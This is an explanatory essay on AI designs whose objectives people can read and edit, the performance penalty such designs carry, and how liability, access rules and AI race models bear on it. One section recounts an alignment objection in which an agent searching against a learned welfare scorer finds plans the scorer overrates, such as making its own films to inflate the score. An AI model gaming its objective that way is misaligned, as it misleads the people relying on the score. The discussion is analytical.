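# How Large a Performance Penalty AI Designs with Inspectable Objectives Can Bear under Competition

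## What an inspectable objective is and why it can cost performance

An AI system has an inspectable objective when a separate part of it scores its possible actions, and people can read, test and edit that part. The usual example is the cost function in a self-driving car's planner, a short piece of code that adds up penalties for collisions, lost time and a rough ride. Engineers can check this objective before they let the car onto a road. The main alternative is end-to-end design, in which engineers train one network to go from input to action, and the running system uses no separate objective.

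Making an AI design's objective inspectable may reduce its performance. The performance penalty is how much worse the design does a task than the best available alternative at equal cost. A company that accepts a large penalty risks losing customers to one that doesn't, unless regulators, insurers or courts offset the disadvantage. The size of that risk depends a good deal on what causes the penalty.

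### A planner that scores its options

In *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023) describe a planner called PDM-Closed, which is a very clear example of a design with an inspectable objective. They built it for nuPlan, a simulator that recreates situations from 1,300 hours of recorded driving.

The planner starts from the centreline of the lane it should follow. It predicts that every other road user will keep its current speed and direction for eight seconds. It then generates fifteen candidate paths by combining five target speeds, from 20% to 100% of the speed limit, with three positions in the lane (the centreline and one metre to either side). It simulates four seconds of the car's motion along each path, scores the result for traffic-rule compliance, progress and comfort, and picks the path with the highest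 score (equivalent to minimising a cost function with the opposite sign). If that path would lead to a collision within two seconds, the planner rejects it and brakes.

The score closely resembles nuPlan's own driving metric, which is a weighted average multiplied by penalties:

$$S(\tau) = \prod_j m_j(\tau) \times \frac{\sum_k w_k\, s_k(\tau)}{\sum_k w_k}$$

Here τ is a candidate path. The terms $s_k$, weighted by $w_k$, measure time to collision, progress, speed-limit compliance and comfort. The multipliers $m_j$ cut the total, usually to zero, if the car causes a collision, leaves the road, drives the wrong way or fails to make progress.

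In an example with invented numbers, a parked van sticks out into the car's lane. Holding speed on the centreline would hit the van, so that option scores zero overall, however smooth the approach. Moving over a metre and slowing down scores 0.6 for progress and 0.8 for comfort, while creeping along behind the van scores 0.2 for progress and 1.0 for comfort. With equal weights, moving over averages 0.7 and creeping averages 0.6, so the car goes round. If comfort has four times the weight of progress, the averages become 0.76 and 0.84, so the car creeps. An engineer who dislikes the creeping can find the weight responsible, change it and run the case again.

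By contrast, *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Naumann, Gu and colleagues, 2025) describes a network, trained at the chip company NVIDIA, that learned by imitating recorded driving. It takes in images from three cameras, the car's speed and acceleration, and a navigation instruction, and outputs fifteen waypoints covering the next three seconds. Nothing inside it corresponds to the weight on comfort. If it creeps behind vans, the engineers can change the training data, retrain it and see whether the creeping stops.

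Engineers write down an objective for every learned system at training time. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (Kapse, 2026), a narrative review of driving designs, notes that developers who use reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) commonly reward progress and penalise collisions. That reward function can look a lot like PDM-Closed's score, but an end-to-end network does not use it once training ends. Reading it therefore shows what the engineers wanted, which may not be what the network does.

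### Modular, interpretable, verifiable

Discussions of self-driving often run three other properties together with a readable objective. They come apart quite easily.

A modular stack splits the work into parts, such as perception, prediction, planning and control, with defined interfaces between them. This split alone does not make the objectives readable. The NVIDIA network, for example, has perception and prediction modules, but neither has a readable objective.

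Interpretability usually means that people can work out why something happened. According to *A Survey of End-to-End Driving* (2020), engineers can trace a malfunction in a modular system back to its initial source. This helps them diagnose faults, but they could see every pedestrian the car has detected and still not know how it trades a pedestrian's safety margin against two seconds of delay.

Verifying a system means showing that a property holds for every input in a stated range. An engineer can verify that PDM-Closed's code brakes whenever the forecast shows a collision within two seconds. But reading the code cannot verify the forecast itself, which assumes that a pedestrian at the kerb will keep moving in a straight line. Kapse lists formally verifiable safety properties for hybrid designs as an open research problem.

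Some designs are borderline cases. *UnsDrive* (2026) mentions driving systems that predict cost maps, in which a network produces the scores. The scoring is separate from the choice of path, but people can hardly read or edit a grid of learned numbers. Hybrid designs are also borderline. A learned component proposes actions, and an explicit objective or set of rules selects, corrects or vetoes them. The objective is fully readable, but it can only choose among the actions that the learned component proposes.

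### LeCun's version for AI in general

Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta and now at his own company, AMI Labs, has proposed the same arrangement as a design for general intelligence. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) describes six modules. Perception estimates the current state of the world. A world model predicts the states that would follow from a sequence of actions. A cost module computes a single number for the agent's "discomfort" in a given state. It consists of an intrinsic cost, which is hard-wired and immutable, and a critic, which learns to predict future values of the intrinsic cost. An actor searches for the action sequence with the lowest predicted cost and outputs the first action. A short-term memory tracks states and costs, and a configurator sets up the other modules for the task at hand.

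In a lecture at Harvard two years later, LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, divided the objective into a task cost, which measures distance from the goal, and guardrail costs, immutable terms meant to ensure safety. The guardrails apply along the whole predicted trajectory. In symbols, the actor solves

$$\min_{a_0,\dots,a_{T-1}} \; C_{\text{task}}(s_T) + \sum_{t=1}^{T} C_{\text{guard}}(s_t), \qquad s_{t+1} = f(s_t, a_t)$$

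where $s_t$ is the state at step $t$, $a_t$ the action and $f$ the world model. LeCun calls this identical to model predictive control, an established engineering method from which PDM-Closed also borrows. For longer tasks he stacks the scheme in levels. Someone travelling from New York University to Paris minimises the distance to Paris at the top level, which sets a subtask of minimising the distance to the airport, and so on down to finding a taxi, with guardrails at each level.

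The driving planner PDM-Closed scores positions and speeds, so anybody can write a term about them. LeCun's world model instead makes its predictions in an abstract representation that it has learned, so a guardrail has to be a function of those learned variables. The critic is also learned, and in 2022 Meta AI listed how to train it as an open question. It is unclear how much of such an objective would remain readable.

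Steven Byrnes, an AI alignment researcher, raises a more basic objection, that giving the objective a separate place does not make it right. *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form*, a reply to him, quotes the argument at length. Suppose developers train a model on human-labelled examples to score how well things are going for the people around the AI, and install it in the cost module. The score model must then generalise to situations unlike any that people labelled, and the critic must generalise to plans unlike any it has encountered. The search makes both problems worse, because a search for low cost will turn up exactly the kind of plan that the scorer wrongly rates as excellent. In Byrnes's toy case, an AI that scores films of happy people highly starts making its own films and finds that certain texture effects raise the score further. He also sees no strong reason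 to expect the terms for human welfare to outweigh the others in the sum.

The reply proposes an extra module, an "Altruism Controller", that would track how much of a plan's appeal comes from terms for human welfare and how much from terms for power and resources, and trigger replanning if the balance was unusual. It also proposes more critics, trained to judge whether a plan is ethically, scientifically and logically sound. It concedes that none of this gives an ironclad guarantee, but notes that most rival approaches to alignment don't either. A commenter answered that they would have no idea what code to write for these critics, even if only one person's opinion counted. This answer is damaging because the attraction of the architecture was that somebody could write its objective down.

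Mistakes in the score cause much less trouble in a car, because a search over fifteen paths within one lane has little room to exploit them. A general agent's search covers everything it might do, which leaves much more room to exploit such mistakes.

### Where the penalty comes from

The most familiar source of the performance penalty is information lost between modules. A planner in a modular stack works only from what perception passes on. In the typical case Kapse gives, the detector outputs a bounding box and a class label for each object and omits the surrounding scene. Later modules cannot recover what the representation leaves out, as *A Survey of End-to-End Driving* observes, and no one can list everything a driver might need. A box labelled "pedestrian", for example, does not show that the pedestrian is looking at her phone. Errors also pass from one module to the next, so one misread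 traffic light can lead the planner to send the car through a junction at the wrong moment.

*Software-Hardware Co-optimization for Modular E2E AV Paradigm* (2026) keeps the modules but lets the planner directly read the learned internal features of the mapping, tracking and occupancy modules. This should recover some of the lost information, but it also gives the planner quantities that have no names, so nobody can write cost terms for them.

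An objective can also leave out something that matters. PDM-Closed never changes lanes because, its designers explain, lane-change attempts often end in collisions while the car is between two lanes, which the metric penalizes heavily. They also found that any single target speed made the car either aggressive or too slow in some scenarios, so the planner tries five. Benchmarks tend to hide this kind of penalty because a written score that closely resembles the metric deciding the contest leaves out hardly anything that counts there. Engineers are not given such a metric for driving on public roads.

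Then there is the computation that search uses at run time. PDM-Closed needs 91 milliseconds per plan, against 7 for a small learned network that Dauner and colleagues trained to forecast the car's path (and which drives far worse). They also measured what the search buys, on a closed-loop score out of 100, meaning that the simulator lets the planner actually steer the car:

| Version of PDM-Closed | Score | Milliseconds per plan |
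|---|---|---|
| Full planner | 92 | 91 |
| No sideways offsets | 89 | 55 |
| No choice of target speeds | 88 | 64 |
| No forecast of other road users | 86 | 90 |

Reducing the number of candidates saves a good deal of time and lowers performance by three or four points, while dropping the forecast lowers it by six points and saves almost no time.

The last source of lost performance is training the parts separately. *A Survey of Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Motion Planning and Control* (2021) makes the standard argument that joint training adapts every intermediate step to the final task, while a pipeline optimises intermediate criteria that people chose, and any part that cannot improve with data becomes the bottleneck. *DriveMamba* (2026) gives an example of this adaptation. Enlarging the shared part of its jointly trained network improved planning but slightly lowered general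 perception scores. Perception of the closest objects in the car's own path, which the network needed for driving, kept improving.

But joint training has a drawback. *Unified Prediction and Planning via Conflict-Aware Disjoint Parameter Training* (2026) starts from the finding that perception and planning can push shared weights in conflicting directions. Its method trains separate parameters for the two groups of tasks and then merges them, which improved an existing end-to-end driving model in both closed-loop tests and tests against recorded driving.

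Lost information and separate training result from modularity, so only the omissions and the search are penalties of the readable objective itself. A designer can keep the objective and still train the rest jointly. In LeCun's proposal, every module is differentiable, so the gradient of the cost can flow back through the world model and perception during learning. Evidence that modular stacks perform worse than end-to-end networks is therefore weaker evidence against inspectable objectives than it looks.

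### When the penalty is negative

An inspectable design can also perform better than an opaque one, for example when its objective is easy to write. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024) reports that rule-based planners beat purely learned ones in closed-loop tests on nuPlan. The simulated traffic follows much the same rules as the winning planner, which may have helped it, but there is also a plausible reason for the advantage. When a network that imitates human drivers makes a small error, the car can end up somewhere no driver in the data had been, and there the network makes a larger error. A planner that simulates and scores its options afresh can correct the drift by picking a path that leads back.

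Scarce data is the other condition. Work on scaling laws, which Naumann and colleagues extend to driving, finds that a learned model's error falls as a power of the amount of training data, roughly $L = \beta x^{c}$ with $c$ negative. Say a hand-written planner has a fixed error $E$. The learned model overtakes it once

$$x > \left(\frac{\beta}{E}\right)^{1/|c|}$$

The exponent makes this threshold very sensitive to the hand-written planner's error. With $|c| = 0.2$, a value picked only for illustration, halving that error multiplies the data that the learned planner needs by 32. A modest improvement to the inspectable design could in principle keep it ahead of a learned competitor for years, or until somebody collects driving data from a whole fleet.

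The formula overstates the strengths of both sides. An inspectable planner usually relies on learned perception, which also improves with data. Low error on recorded driving is also a poor guide to driving well. Dauner and colleagues found that the two were negatively correlated on nuPlan.

### Three alignment taxes

Language model researchers discuss similar costs as an "alignment tax", which is any extra cost of making an AI system safe or aligned. In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Jan Leike, who worked on OpenAI's early instruction-following model InstructGPT, describes three kinds. A performance tax is a loss of capability compared with an unaligned baseline. A development tax is the extra effort and expense, which he guesses was 5–20% of GPT-3's development cost for InstructGPT. A time-to-deployment tax is the delay before release, which was about nine months for GPT-3 and about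 three months once OpenAI could reuse its code and data.

The performance penalty of an inspectable design corresponds to the performance tax, which Leike measures as the percentage of extra computation the aligned model needs at run time to match the baseline's performance. A model that must always generate two answers and keep the better one (best-of-2) has a tax of 100%. Leike gives a tax of 40% for a model that needs best-of-4 on a tenth of its tasks, but it should be 30% if only the extra answers are counted, as in the first example.

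For the planner, lost performance can be expressed as extra run time. Adding sideways offsets raises PDM-Closed's score from 89 to 92 and its run time from 55 to 91 milliseconds, an increase of about 65%. Extra run time can't make up for some of the other losses, because more search won't recover a fact that perception discarded or make the planner optimize for something its objective omits. The car's deadline also limits how much run time can be added. A car that must replan ten times a second has 100 milliseconds per plan, and PDM-Closed already uses 91 of them on the hardware used to time it.

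Leike's taxes can also be negative. In OpenAI's human evaluations, people preferred answers from the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to answers from the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, because the larger model hadn't been trained to help them.

Leike suggests that even a 10% tax might be prohibitive in a competitive market, since customers who buy a model through an API can easily switch suppliers. This is his judgment and isn't based on sales data. He accepts a far higher tax outside the market. If automated alignment research costs 1% of what it costs to develop a new AI system, a 1,000% tax would raise the cost of that research to only 11% of the development cost.

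## The break-even penalty for a single firm

The break-even penalty is the largest performance penalty at which a firm still earns as much from the inspectable design as from the alternative. Leike's figure of 10% is a judgment about customers. The break-even penalty also takes into account the damages the firm will pay and the chance that an authority keeps one of the designs off the market.

### The formula

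Take a firm that sells a service by the unit, such as a robotaxi ride. Its margin on each ride, before the costs of harm and compliance, is $v$ with the end-to-end design and $(1-d)v$ with the inspectable one, where $d$ is the performance penalty. A ride causes expected harm $h_E$ or $h_I$, and the firm pays a share $L$ of it. Complying with the rules costs $k_E$ or $k_I$. With probability $q$, an authority refuses the end-to-end design and the firm earns nothing from it. The firm is indifferent when

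$$(1-d)v - L h_I - k_I = (1-q)(v - L h_E - k_E)$$

Solving for $d$ gives the break-even penalty:

$$d^* = q + \frac{(1-q)(L h_E + k_E) - (L h_I + k_I)}{v}$$

In an invented example, the margin is $1.00 a ride, the expected harm is 10 cents for the end-to-end design and 6 cents for the inspectable one, and compliance costs 5 cents for either. If the firm pays for all the harm and faces no risk of refusal, the end-to-end design earns 85 cents. The inspectable design earns 89 cents minus the penalty, so the break-even penalty is 4%. A 10% chance of refusal cuts the end-to-end design's expected earnings to 76.5 cents and raises the break-even penalty to 12.5%.

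| Chance that the authority refuses the end-to-end design | Firm pays all the harm | Firm pays half the harm |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4% | 2% |
| 10% | 12.5% | 11% |
| 50% | 46.5% | 47% |
| 100% | 89% | 92% |

Access rules can offset far larger performance penalties than liability can. With full liability, each percentage point of refusal risk adds 0.85 points to the break-even penalty. Liability alone can add at most the difference in harm between the two designs, which is 4 cents here. To match a 10% chance of refusal, that difference would have to be 12.5 cents, but the end-to-end design causes only 10 cents of harm in total.

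With these numbers, liability favors the inspectable design only if the risk that the authority refuses the alternative is below 40%. Above that, liability works slightly against the inspectable design, because a firm using it is certain to be on the market and pays for its harm on every ride, while a firm using the alternative pays only if the authority approves that design.

The break-even penalty depends on the difference in refusal risk between the designs. If the authority is equally likely to refuse both, the break-even penalty at full liability returns to 4%. The formula also assumes that a refused firm saves its compliance costs. If the firm spends the 5 cents before the authority decides, the break-even penalty at a 50% risk rises from 46.5% to 49%.

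A loss of margin also differs from a loss of performance. Suppose the ride sells for $3 and costs $2 to provide, and customers will pay 4% less for a ride that is 4% worse. The firm then loses 12 cents, or 12% of its margin, so a break-even penalty of 4% of margin allows a performance shortfall of only 1.3%. Customers may respond less smoothly, though. *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs* (2026) models buyers who pay for a language model only if its quality reaches the threshold their task requires. With a small shortfall, the firm then loses all its revenue from buyers whose threshold lies just above the quality it can offer, but none from buyers with low thresholds.

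### When customers can leave

So far the firm sells the same number of rides whichever design it picks. With a rival in the market, some customers will leave. Economists often describe such choices with a logit model, in which each customer weighs performance against personal tastes that look random from outside. If prices are equal and the firm has one rival with no penalty, its share of customers is

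$$\text{share} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{sd}}$$

where $s$ is the customers' sensitivity to performance. Without a penalty the two firms split the market equally. A 10% penalty leaves the firm with about 38% of customers if the sensitivity is 5, and about 12% if it is 20.

This makes the break-even penalty much smaller. Suppose the penalty drives away customers but doesn't change the firm's margin per ride. In the invented example with full liability and no refusal risk, the inspectable design earns 89 cents a ride against 85 for the alternative, so the firm can lose about 4.5% of its rides and still break even. The break-even penalty is 1.8% if the sensitivity is 5, and 0.45% if it is 20.

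An access rule helps more here, because an authority that refuses the end-to-end design will refuse it to the rival too. If there is a 10% chance of refusal, and all customers would then ride with the inspectable firm, the break-even penalty rises to 11% at the lower sensitivity and 2.7% at the higher one.

Switching costs protect whichever firm already has the customers. If customers of the inspectable product would accept 5% worse performance to avoid switching, a 10% penalty affects them like a 5% penalty. At a sensitivity of 20, the firm then keeps 27% of them instead of 12%. But if the customers already use the rival's product, the switching cost adds to the penalty, and the inspectable product wins only 5% of them.

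Products differ vertically when all customers would agree which is better at the same price, and horizontally when they would disagree. A performance penalty is a vertical difference, and customers are less sensitive to it in a market where many of them have other reasons to prefer one product.

### Is 10% prohibitive?

Leike reasons that 10% more computation makes a supplier 10% more expensive, which holds only if price is proportional to computation. He also assumes that no one enforces universal alignment standards, which corresponds to a refusal risk of zero. *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* gives the example of DALL·E 2, OpenAI's image generator, which launched with stricter safety restrictions than Stable Diffusion and Midjourney and was less widely adopted. Leike notes that the products also differed in several other ways.

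*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) has since provided better evidence. It studied prices and usage on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can access hundreds of language models. Several companies often host the same open model there, so a customer can change host without changing model. The paper estimated a price elasticity of about −1.1 between such hosts, which means a host charging 10% more loses about 10% of its usage. In the two-firm logit model, this would correspond to a sensitivity of about 2, well below both values used above.

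The estimate is surprisingly low for a nearly identical product, but it comes from day-to-day price changes, whereas Leike was worried about losing customers in the long run. OpenRouter's software also picks the host for some requests, so not all of the response comes from customers.

Comparisons between different models also suggest that price and measured ability leave much of the variation in usage unexplained. Demirer and colleagues found that open models cost about 87% less than closed ones with the same score on an index of intelligence tests. Yet the open models' share of usage was about 25% in January 2025, peaked at 45% in August and was back at 25% by December. Nagle and Yue (2025) found that closed models accounted for 80% of usage on OpenRouter despite costing six times as much, though they estimate that OpenRouter handles just under 1% of the market.

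*Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025) reports that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet had more usage in the same marketplace than Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was cheaper and scored higher on a coding benchmark. Claude cost $3 per million tokens (the chunks of text by which suppliers bill) and scored 60.4%, while Gemini cost $1.25 and scored 72.9%. Google was limiting how much developers could use the early free version of Gemini, which reduced Gemini's usage.

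Developers who paid more for Claude may have found it better at their work than the benchmark indicated, so this evidence does not show that customers accept a worse product. An inspectable design with a true performance penalty is worse at the customer's actual task, and brand or habit would have to make up for it.

Many customers buy less than the best when it is cheaper. In December 2025, 90% of the tokens on OpenRouter came from models scoring about 60 points or lower on the intelligence index, when the best model scored above 70. But the discount can be steep. Across models, a one-point difference in score went with a 3.9% difference in price. At that rate, a 10% shortfall from 60 points, or six points, would mean a price about 21% lower. The relationship is loose, since the score alone explained only a tenth of the variation in prices. A firm with the same costs as its rivals would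 still struggle to offer such a discount.

The tolerable penalty also depends on what the model is used for. On OpenRouter, the models used for programming had an average score of 0.51, compared with 0.32 for translation. Leike's 10% is therefore plausible for a supplier of coding models with the same costs as its rivals, but too pessimistic for the market as a whole.

Customers may become more sensitive to performance differences if they delegate buying to AI agents. *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory* (2026) reviews early evidence that such agents choose more uniformly than people do and concentrate demand on a few products. In the logit model, less varied tastes mean higher sensitivity. The review adds that updating the model behind an agent can shift market shares substantially, so a firm could lose customers even if its product gets no worse.

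### Harm the firm never pays for

Liability supports a penalty only as far as the firm expects to pay. Economists call a party that can't pay in full "judgment proof", and Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, worked out how this changes its behaviour. An injurer with assets of $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 exactly like one of $30,000. With assets $y$, potential harm $h$ and a probability of accident $p(x)$ that falls as spending on care $x$ rises, it minimises

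$$x + p(x)\min(y, h)$$

A firm that can pay for only part of the harm it causes takes less care than it would if it had to pay for all of it. In the robotaxi example, a firm that could pay for only 30% of the harm would have $L = 0.3$ and, without an access rule, a break-even penalty of 1.2%.

*Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures* (Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan) separates this problem from the failure to identify the injurer. The effects of the two problems multiply, so if victims also trace the harm to the firm only half the time, $L$ drops to 0.15 and the break-even penalty to 0.6%.

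Tracing harm to an AI developer may be hard. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) points out that a developer can argue it could not have foreseen an autonomous agent's actions, or that a user who bypassed the model's safeguards broke the chain of causation. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) describes AI legal services as a classic judgment-proof case. Providers are often young companies with little money, many limit their liability by contract, and customers who chose an AI because they couldn't afford a lawyer would struggle to pay for a lawsuit.

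Solvency is less of a problem for the largest developers. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, concludes that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could pay a liability of $20 billion, roughly what he thinks insurers could cover, and that many AI startups plausibly couldn't. His figures are from mid-2025, and OpenAI and Anthropic have since grown so much that they are probably now closer to the first group. Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, had expected insolvency to be the industry's main distortion but changed his mind. He doubts that Sam Altman or Elon Musk would act much differently if their companies had to hold $20 billion in cash, because they believe they are racing for an enormous market. If he's right, even full liability might affect the choice of design less than the formula implies.

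The break-even penalty also depends on the legal rule. Under strict liability, a firm pays for whatever harm it causes. Under negligence, as Shavell explains, a firm that takes proper care pays nothing, which gives it a stronger incentive to take care. If courts accepted the inspectable design as proper care and treated the end-to-end design as negligent, the inspectable firm would also save its own 6 cents of liability, and the break-even penalty in the example would rise from 4% to 10%.

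Compulsory insurance is one remedy for firms with too few assets to pay for the harm they might cause. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, gives the case of someone with $100,000 who has a 1% chance of causing $1 million of harm. Uninsured, this person faces an expected cost of $1,000, a tenth of the expected harm. A requirement to buy $500,000 of cover raises that to a premium of $5,000, half of the expected harm. Cover also strengthens the person's reason to be careful if the insurer can observe care and set the premium accordingly, but weakens it otherwise.

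Inspectable designs might do well under such a requirement, because an insurer can read a cost function much as it can check that a factory has sprinklers. Shavell also considers requiring firms to hold minimum assets, but this shuts out small firms that could have paid for the harm they cause on average.

### If the inspectable design is no safer

The example assumes that the inspectable design causes 40% less harm, which isn't guaranteed because a planner can be readable and still wrong. If both designs cause 10 cents of harm, the inspectable design has no liability savings to offset a performance penalty. If it causes 12 cents and the other design still causes 10, it must perform 2% better to break even.

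An access rule still lets a firm bear a performance penalty in these cases. When the designs cause equal harm and the chance of refusal is 10%, the break-even penalty is 8.5%. The rule can therefore keep a worse product in the market without preventing any accidents if the authority accepts designs because they are readable and never checks how much harm they cause.

### Minimum quality standards

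Economists have studied a similar instrument, the minimum quality standard, which bars products below a set level. For a product that falls short, the refusal risk is 100%. The classic argument for such standards is that when buyers can't observe quality, good producers earn no more than bad ones, so quality deteriorates. Leland showed in 1979 that a minimum standard improves welfare in some markets of this kind, but that an industry allowed to write its own standard will probably set it too high. Metzger re-examined the argument in a working paper for the US Federal Trade Commission and found that a standard may or may not be desirable when buyers can't observe quality.

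Buyers of an AI system usually can't see how much harm it will do to others, and may not care, so a safer design may earn no premium. A safety standard can make up for the missing premium, but only if it applies to the company that chooses the design. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a developer that builds a general AI system and a specialist that adapts it for a particular use. In this model, a weak standard imposed on the specialist alone can make the final product less safe.

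An example with invented numbers, using the simplest version of their model, shows why. The product earns $4 for each unit of safety, which the two companies split equally, and each company's cost is the square of the units it adds. Without regulation, each adds one unit, so the product has two and the developer makes $3. If a regulator requires the specialist's product to reach 1.6 units, the developer can add nothing, leave the specialist to add all 1.6, and make $3.20. The product's safety then falls from 2 to 1.6. Requiring the developer to add at least one unit brings it back to 2.

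Similarly, a carmaker that buys its driving software bears the risk of refusal by the authority, but the supplier picks the design and may not lose much from a refusal.

### A penalty that grows

The formula treats the penalty as fixed, but the penalty grows if the rival design improves faster. Suppose the inspectable design starts 4% behind and improves by 8% a year, while the end-to-end design improves by 10%. After five years, the inspectable design is 12.4% behind. A firm that just broke even on full liability at the start would then need about a 10% chance that the authority refuses its competitor's design in order to break even.

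Language model customers notice improvements quickly. Demirer and colleagues found that the leading model on OpenRouter typically stayed in the lead for only a few months, and that none of the ten most-used models in December 2025 had been available that February.

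## Models and experiments on competition over safety

The break-even formula assumes that the rival's choices stay the same. A real rival may respond when a firm adopts a weaker design, either by easing off too or by exploiting its advantage. Game theorists analyse such situations by looking for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player can gain by changing only their own. Most of the models below concern races to build very powerful AI. The models include a quantity called safety, which reduces speed or performance, but none of them represents an AI's architecture. An inspectable design would be one way to increase safety.

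### When the highest score wins

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) proposed a simple model that much of the later work builds on. Each of $n$ teams has a random capability between 0 and a maximum $\mu$, and chooses a safety level $s$ between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. That AI succeeds with probability $s$ and otherwise causes a disaster, which is worth 0 to everyone. Success is worth 1 to the winner and $1-e$ to each other team, where $e$ is the teams' enmity, so when $e = 1$ a rival's success is as bad for a team as a disaster.

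A team that lowers its safety is more likely to win, but its victory is more dangerous. If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, these effects balance at a safety level of $s = \mu/(en)$, or at full safety if that value exceeds 1.

If all capabilities are public, the leader's choice of safety depends on its margin $\Delta$ over the runner-up. To overtake a leader with safety $s$, the runner-up would have to cut its own safety to just below $s-\Delta$. Its expected payoff would then be about $s-\Delta$ instead of $(1-e)s$, so overtaking isn't worthwhile if $s \le \Delta/e$. The leader therefore chooses a safety of $\Delta/e$, up to a maximum of 1.

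With $\mu = 2$, so that skill matters up to twice as much as skipping every precaution, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | No capability known | Each team knows its own | All capabilities public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Enmity always raises the risk, and adding teams usually does too. Adding teams can lower the risk when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal, because only weak teams then cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to win against more rivals. With $\mu = 4$ and an enmity of 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 4.7% to 4.0%.

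The result on information is more contested. Ignorance about capabilities is always safest in this model, but Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, cite later work in which revealing capabilities reduces risk, unless the race is highly rivalrous and cutting corners on safety almost guarantees victory.

Teams in the model can trim safety by any amount, whereas a team choosing an architecture either adopts the inspectable design or doesn't. Suppose the inspectable design takes a fixed amount off a team's score and succeeds with probability 0.9, against 0.6 for the alternative, and that capabilities are public. A leader whose margin exceeds this penalty can adopt the inspectable design alone and still win. With a smaller margin, it needs the runner-up to adopt the design too. The runner-up can then win with the riskier design, which is worth 0.6 to it, or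 let the leader win with the safer one, which is worth $0.9(1-e)$, where $e$ is enmity. It prefers to let the leader win if enmity is below one third. But both teams choosing the riskier design is also an equilibrium, so they would have to coordinate on the safer one.

In this example, the size of the penalty makes no difference once it exceeds the leader's margin. A firm with a small lead would find a 10% penalty as hard to bear as a 30% one. The model provides no way to convert lost performance on a real task into points of score, so it can't be used to determine which real penalties exceed which real leads.

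Sharing the prize would lower enmity. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds a pledge by every firm to donate part of any enormous profits. If firms pledge half of those profits, and regard the donation as 40% as bad as a disaster, effective enmity falls by 37.5%. A leader with a margin of 0.5 and an enmity of 1 would then raise its safety from 0.5 to 0.8.

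### Dividing compute between safety and performance

Jensen and colleagues let developers buy their capability. Each one buys computing power and divides it into $X_p$ for performance and $X_s$ for safety, which produce

$$p = B X_p^{\beta}, \qquad s = A X_s^{\alpha} p^{-\theta}$$

Here $p$ is performance and $s$ is the odds that the developer avoids causing a disaster. The constants $A$ and $B$ measure productivity, while $\alpha$ and $\beta$ measure how quickly each output grows with compute. The parameter $\theta$ measures the safety tax. A 1% increase in performance lowers the odds of safety by about $\theta$%, unless the developer spends more on safety. Jensen and colleagues call this sensitivity the safety elasticity of performance. It can be zero or negative where only safe products sell, and they suggest self-driving cars as a possible case.

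If a developer doubles both kinds of spending, its odds of safety are multiplied by $2^{\alpha-\theta\beta}$. With $\alpha$ and $\beta$ both at 0.5, the odds rise by 19% if $\theta$ is 0.5 and fall by 16% if $\theta$ is 1.5. More expensive compute therefore makes identical developers safer only if $\theta > \alpha/\beta$.

Subsidies can reduce safety for a related reason. When $\theta$ is high, subsidising a laggard's compute brings the competitors closer together, and both cut safety to get ahead. It is then usually better to subsidise the more productive developer, because a developer with a comfortable lead can be more careful. Subsidising a developer that takes safety only somewhat more seriously than its rivals often lowers overall safety too. But if the subsidy is so large that nobody else can compete, the chance of a safe outcome approaches 100%.

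A government might want to subsidise companies that use inspectable designs. If the performance penalty makes these companies trail, the subsidy goes to laggards, and whether it helps depends on $\theta$. Jensen and colleagues found their equilibria numerically for chosen parameter values, and they note that researchers know much less about how safety scales with compute than about how performance does.

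Falling behind matters less in their contest than in *Racing to the Precipice*, because a developer's chance of winning equals its share of total performance. If two developers are otherwise equal, a 10% performance penalty lowers one developer's chance of winning from 50% to 47.4%, whereas in the earlier model the same developer could lose the race outright. If the developer would lose only the prize in a disaster, it breaks even when the inspectable design raises the overall chance of avoiding disaster from 90% to 95%. The tolerable penalty depends heavily on the contest rule, which each paper assumes.

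Firms may also respond to a gain in safety by taking more risk to improve performance, which economists call risk compensation. Modeling Cooperation, a group that built an interactive version of a related model with Robert Trager, describes a breakthrough that makes alignment easy. Companies respond by building riskier, more capable systems, and competition can cancel the whole benefit. The exception is a company already at the limit of achievable performance, which cannot trade the added safety for more performance. An inspectable objective could make risk compensation easier, because engineers could find the weight it places on caution and lower it.

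### More firms, less safety

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety while racing to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people across a wide range of cognitive tasks. When a fixed pool of resources is split among more firms, they put more of it into speed, and the risk of catastrophe rises. Beyond a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win (Harris School of Public Policy, 2026).

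Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. When the number of firms is below the critical number, it can also improve safety, because firms spend some of the resources on precautions, but above that number it raises risk. This complicates the case for restricting compute.

Fragmentation would also make a design with a fixed development cost harder to afford. If an inspectable design costs each firm $0.5 billion and the industry's $10 billion is split equally, the design takes 10% of each firm's budget with two firms and 25% with five. This calculation is not part of the model, in which firms can buy any amount of safety.

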